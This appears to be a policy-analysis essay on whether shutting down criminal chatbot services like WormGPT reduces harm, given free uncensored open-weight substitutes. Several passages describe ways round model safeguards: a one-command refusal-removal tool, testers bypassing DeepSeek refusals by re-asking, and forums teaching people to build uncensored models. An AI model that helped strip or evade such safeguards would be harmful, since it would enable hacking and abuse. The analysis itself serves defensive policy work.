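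Counting customers can give a misleading value for *d*, because the most harmful customers are probably also the most likely to move. For example, a service might have 900 curious customers who cause 10% of the harm and 100 criminals who cause the other 90%. If 30% of the curious customers and 90% of the criminals move, they make up only 36% of customers but account for 84% of the harm. The net reduction is then 13%, whereas using the headcount would give 51%.

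### How easy is it to get a model without safeguards?

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some knowledge of how the model works internally. Then a free tool let people do it with a single command. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 newly uncensored models a month on Hugging Face before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterward.

Most customers wouldn't need the tool, because thousands of finished versions are already online. 10a Labs counted 11,635 originals and repackaged copies. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 11,598, but the totals are close only by chance. The earlier count also includes ordinary models that never had strong safeguards, and about three quarters of it is compressed copies. Neither total helps much in estimating *d*, since a customer needs only one model that works.

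Download figures are also a poor guide to criminal demand. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Ten models account for almost half of the total, and most of the ten are general-purpose models with many lawful uses.

Removing the models from Hugging Face would be difficult. Lin and colleagues also found a third of them on five other hosting sites, mainly two Chinese ones. One account that had published 936 repackaged copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but 10a Labs says copies of that account's models are still available elsewhere. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so acting against those accounts would slow the supply more than acting against the original creators, though it wouldn't affect copies people already have.

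Some customers may not need an uncensored version. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its testing of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers got around this by asking again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits.

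### Hardware and cost

A small model runs on a good home computer, and the free program Ollama can download and start one with a single command. In August 2025, models that fitted on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. A top gaming card costs under $2,500, according to a copy of that analysis on Longterm Wiki, which also says that developers of small models tend to tune them for particular tests, so they may be further behind the best models in real use.

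The best open-weight models are far too big for such a card. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). The largest models in the graphics-card analysis have about 40 billion, so Kimi is roughly 75 times their size. Anyone who wants to use it must rent powerful computers or pay a company that already runs it.

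Renting is cheap, however. AISI compared the cost of long attempts to break into a simulated company network. Each attempt used 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Companies also openly sell access to uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its own. Ten thousand requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $2, plus a charge for the answers, while WormGPT 4 costs $50 a month. At least one imitation of WormGPT already uses Venice.ai's service or a model Venice.ai commissioned.

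Hosted models are a less reliable alternative for these customers than downloaded ones, because a hosting company can close accounts and must satisfy its own payment companies. If the main hosts refused customers who asked for help with crime, *d* would fall among people without suitable hardware. But there are many hosts, and offering an uncensored text model is usually legal.

### People pay for models they could download free

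Many customers evidently would rather pay for a convenient service than download a free model. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had more than 14,000 active users and charged subscribers $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found that two of its models were free downloads the company had renamed. They also found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid. The service also offered voice calls and access to GPT-4, so these subscribers were buying more than the free models.

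FreedomGPT is a clearer example. It charged for messages, but Lin and colleagues found in *Malla* that its own code repository linked to a free copy of what appeared to be the same model.

Software developers also seem to care more about how easy models are to use than how many they can choose from. The number of GitHub applications built on uncensored models began rising quickly in mid-2025, as Ollama became easier to use and months before the one-command tool caused a surge of new models. Of the applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

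Unit 42 says the difficulty of finding and setting up a model often deters new users. In its tests, the free chatbot KawaiiGPT took less than five minutes to set up on most versions of Linux. That is quick for a programmer, but most home computers don't run Linux. KawaiiGPT's self-reported total was about 500 registered users, so a free alternative that is easy to set up doesn't necessarily attract many people.

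All this evidence comes from people who had a convenient service available, and they might set up their own model if they lost it. Help with this is easy to find. Of 32 forum listings about uncensored models, 12 taught readers how to build their own, and one member shared a script for a home-made version of DarkGPT. An ordinary chatbot will also explain how to install a model, because installing one is legal.

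### How good are the substitutes?

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones on most published measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking ability.

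AISI used both 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks. The main network test was a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
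| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. But AISI says its method probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made little effort to get their best performance. In AISI's internal tests of models from most of 2025, the gap in hacking ability had been six to ten months.

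Because *h* compares the substitute with the service that shut down, a substitute's lag behind the best closed model doesn't directly determine it. Many illicit services use old or small models, as the original WormGPT did. 10a Labs describes a pair of hacking chatbots built on a version of Mixtral, another old open-weight model. Someone who moved from one of these to a current open-weight model would get a much more capable model, so *h* could exceed 1. Customers lose capability only if their service ran on one of the newest closed models, and a free model will probably catch up within months.

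The value of *h* also depends on the task. Writing a phishing email is easy for any recent model, so moving to a free one makes almost no difference. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, though Mozilla advocates open models.

Closed models have a clearer advantage in difficult hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. Researchers ran the experiment, so it shows what a skilled person with some money could do, but not whether a typical WormGPT customer could do the same.

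The easiest substitutes to run are usually the weakest. A customer can run a small model on an ordinary laptop, but *h* is lower because the model is weaker. Using the best open-weight model takes more money or skill, so fewer customers would switch to it, which lowers *d*. Combining the highest plausible *d* with the highest plausible *h* would therefore exaggerate how much harm comes back.

### Removing hacking material before release

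Developers can make substitutes less useful by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. It removed hacking material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises, in which the model learns by trial and error. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that extended what AI can do in hacking.

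Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which involved exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

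The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about nine tenths as many tasks as the unfiltered version. Using that ratio as *h*, if 90% of suppressed users moved to the released model, the net reduction would be roughly 15% instead of 8%. This assumes that the closed service was as capable as the unfiltered Kimi and that harm rises in proportion to the test score, neither of which is likely to be exactly true.

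Filtering is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A single command can remove refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and training the model on it, which most customers could not do with a 3-trillion-parameter model.

Filtering one model has limited benefit because customers can switch to another. DeepSeek's rival model scored higher than the filtered Kimi, and if customers switched to it, the net reduction in the example would fall to about 12%. Filtering therefore works much better if every leading developer does it. InternetUA reports that in October China proposed export controls on technology for generating malware with AI. The report doesn't say whether the controls would apply to downloadable models, but if they did, they could push other Chinese developers to follow Moonshot.

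General progress may also outpace filtering. The released Kimi solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor despite the cuts, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming.

### Is it still worth closing these services?

The argument that suppression is nearly pointless depends on free models being good and remaining available. Closing a service removes a seller, but its customers can get an equal or better model for free, and removing one copy of that model leaves others online. Suppression could even make misuse harder to detect, because an AI company may notice criminal requests that pass through its own systems, while nobody monitors a model on a customer's own computer.

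The opposing argument is that small obstacles put most people off because they are lazy, impatient or unskilled. The best evidence from booters comes from vDOS, where only 11% of PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a figure cited by Collier and colleagues. If the same share of suppressed AI users moved to an equally harmful substitute, the net reduction in the example would be 71%.

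That figure probably doesn't apply to criminal chatbots, because it measures how many people changed their payment method at one booter, not how many gave up buying attacks.

For booter customers, switching to Bitcoin took extra effort and got them the same attacks at the same price, whereas a chatbot customer who installs a free model never has to pay again. Someone who knows how to use malicious code, a skill no booter customer needed, is also less likely to give up over installing a program.

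The vDOS figure is a better guide to services that make fake nudes, because their customers need no skill now but would have to learn new software to run an image model at home. Determined users already run models at home, and some saved thousands of Civitai's models when the site banned depictions of real people. But a teenager who wants one picture of a classmate may well not bother, and preventing that picture matters even if determined users carry on.
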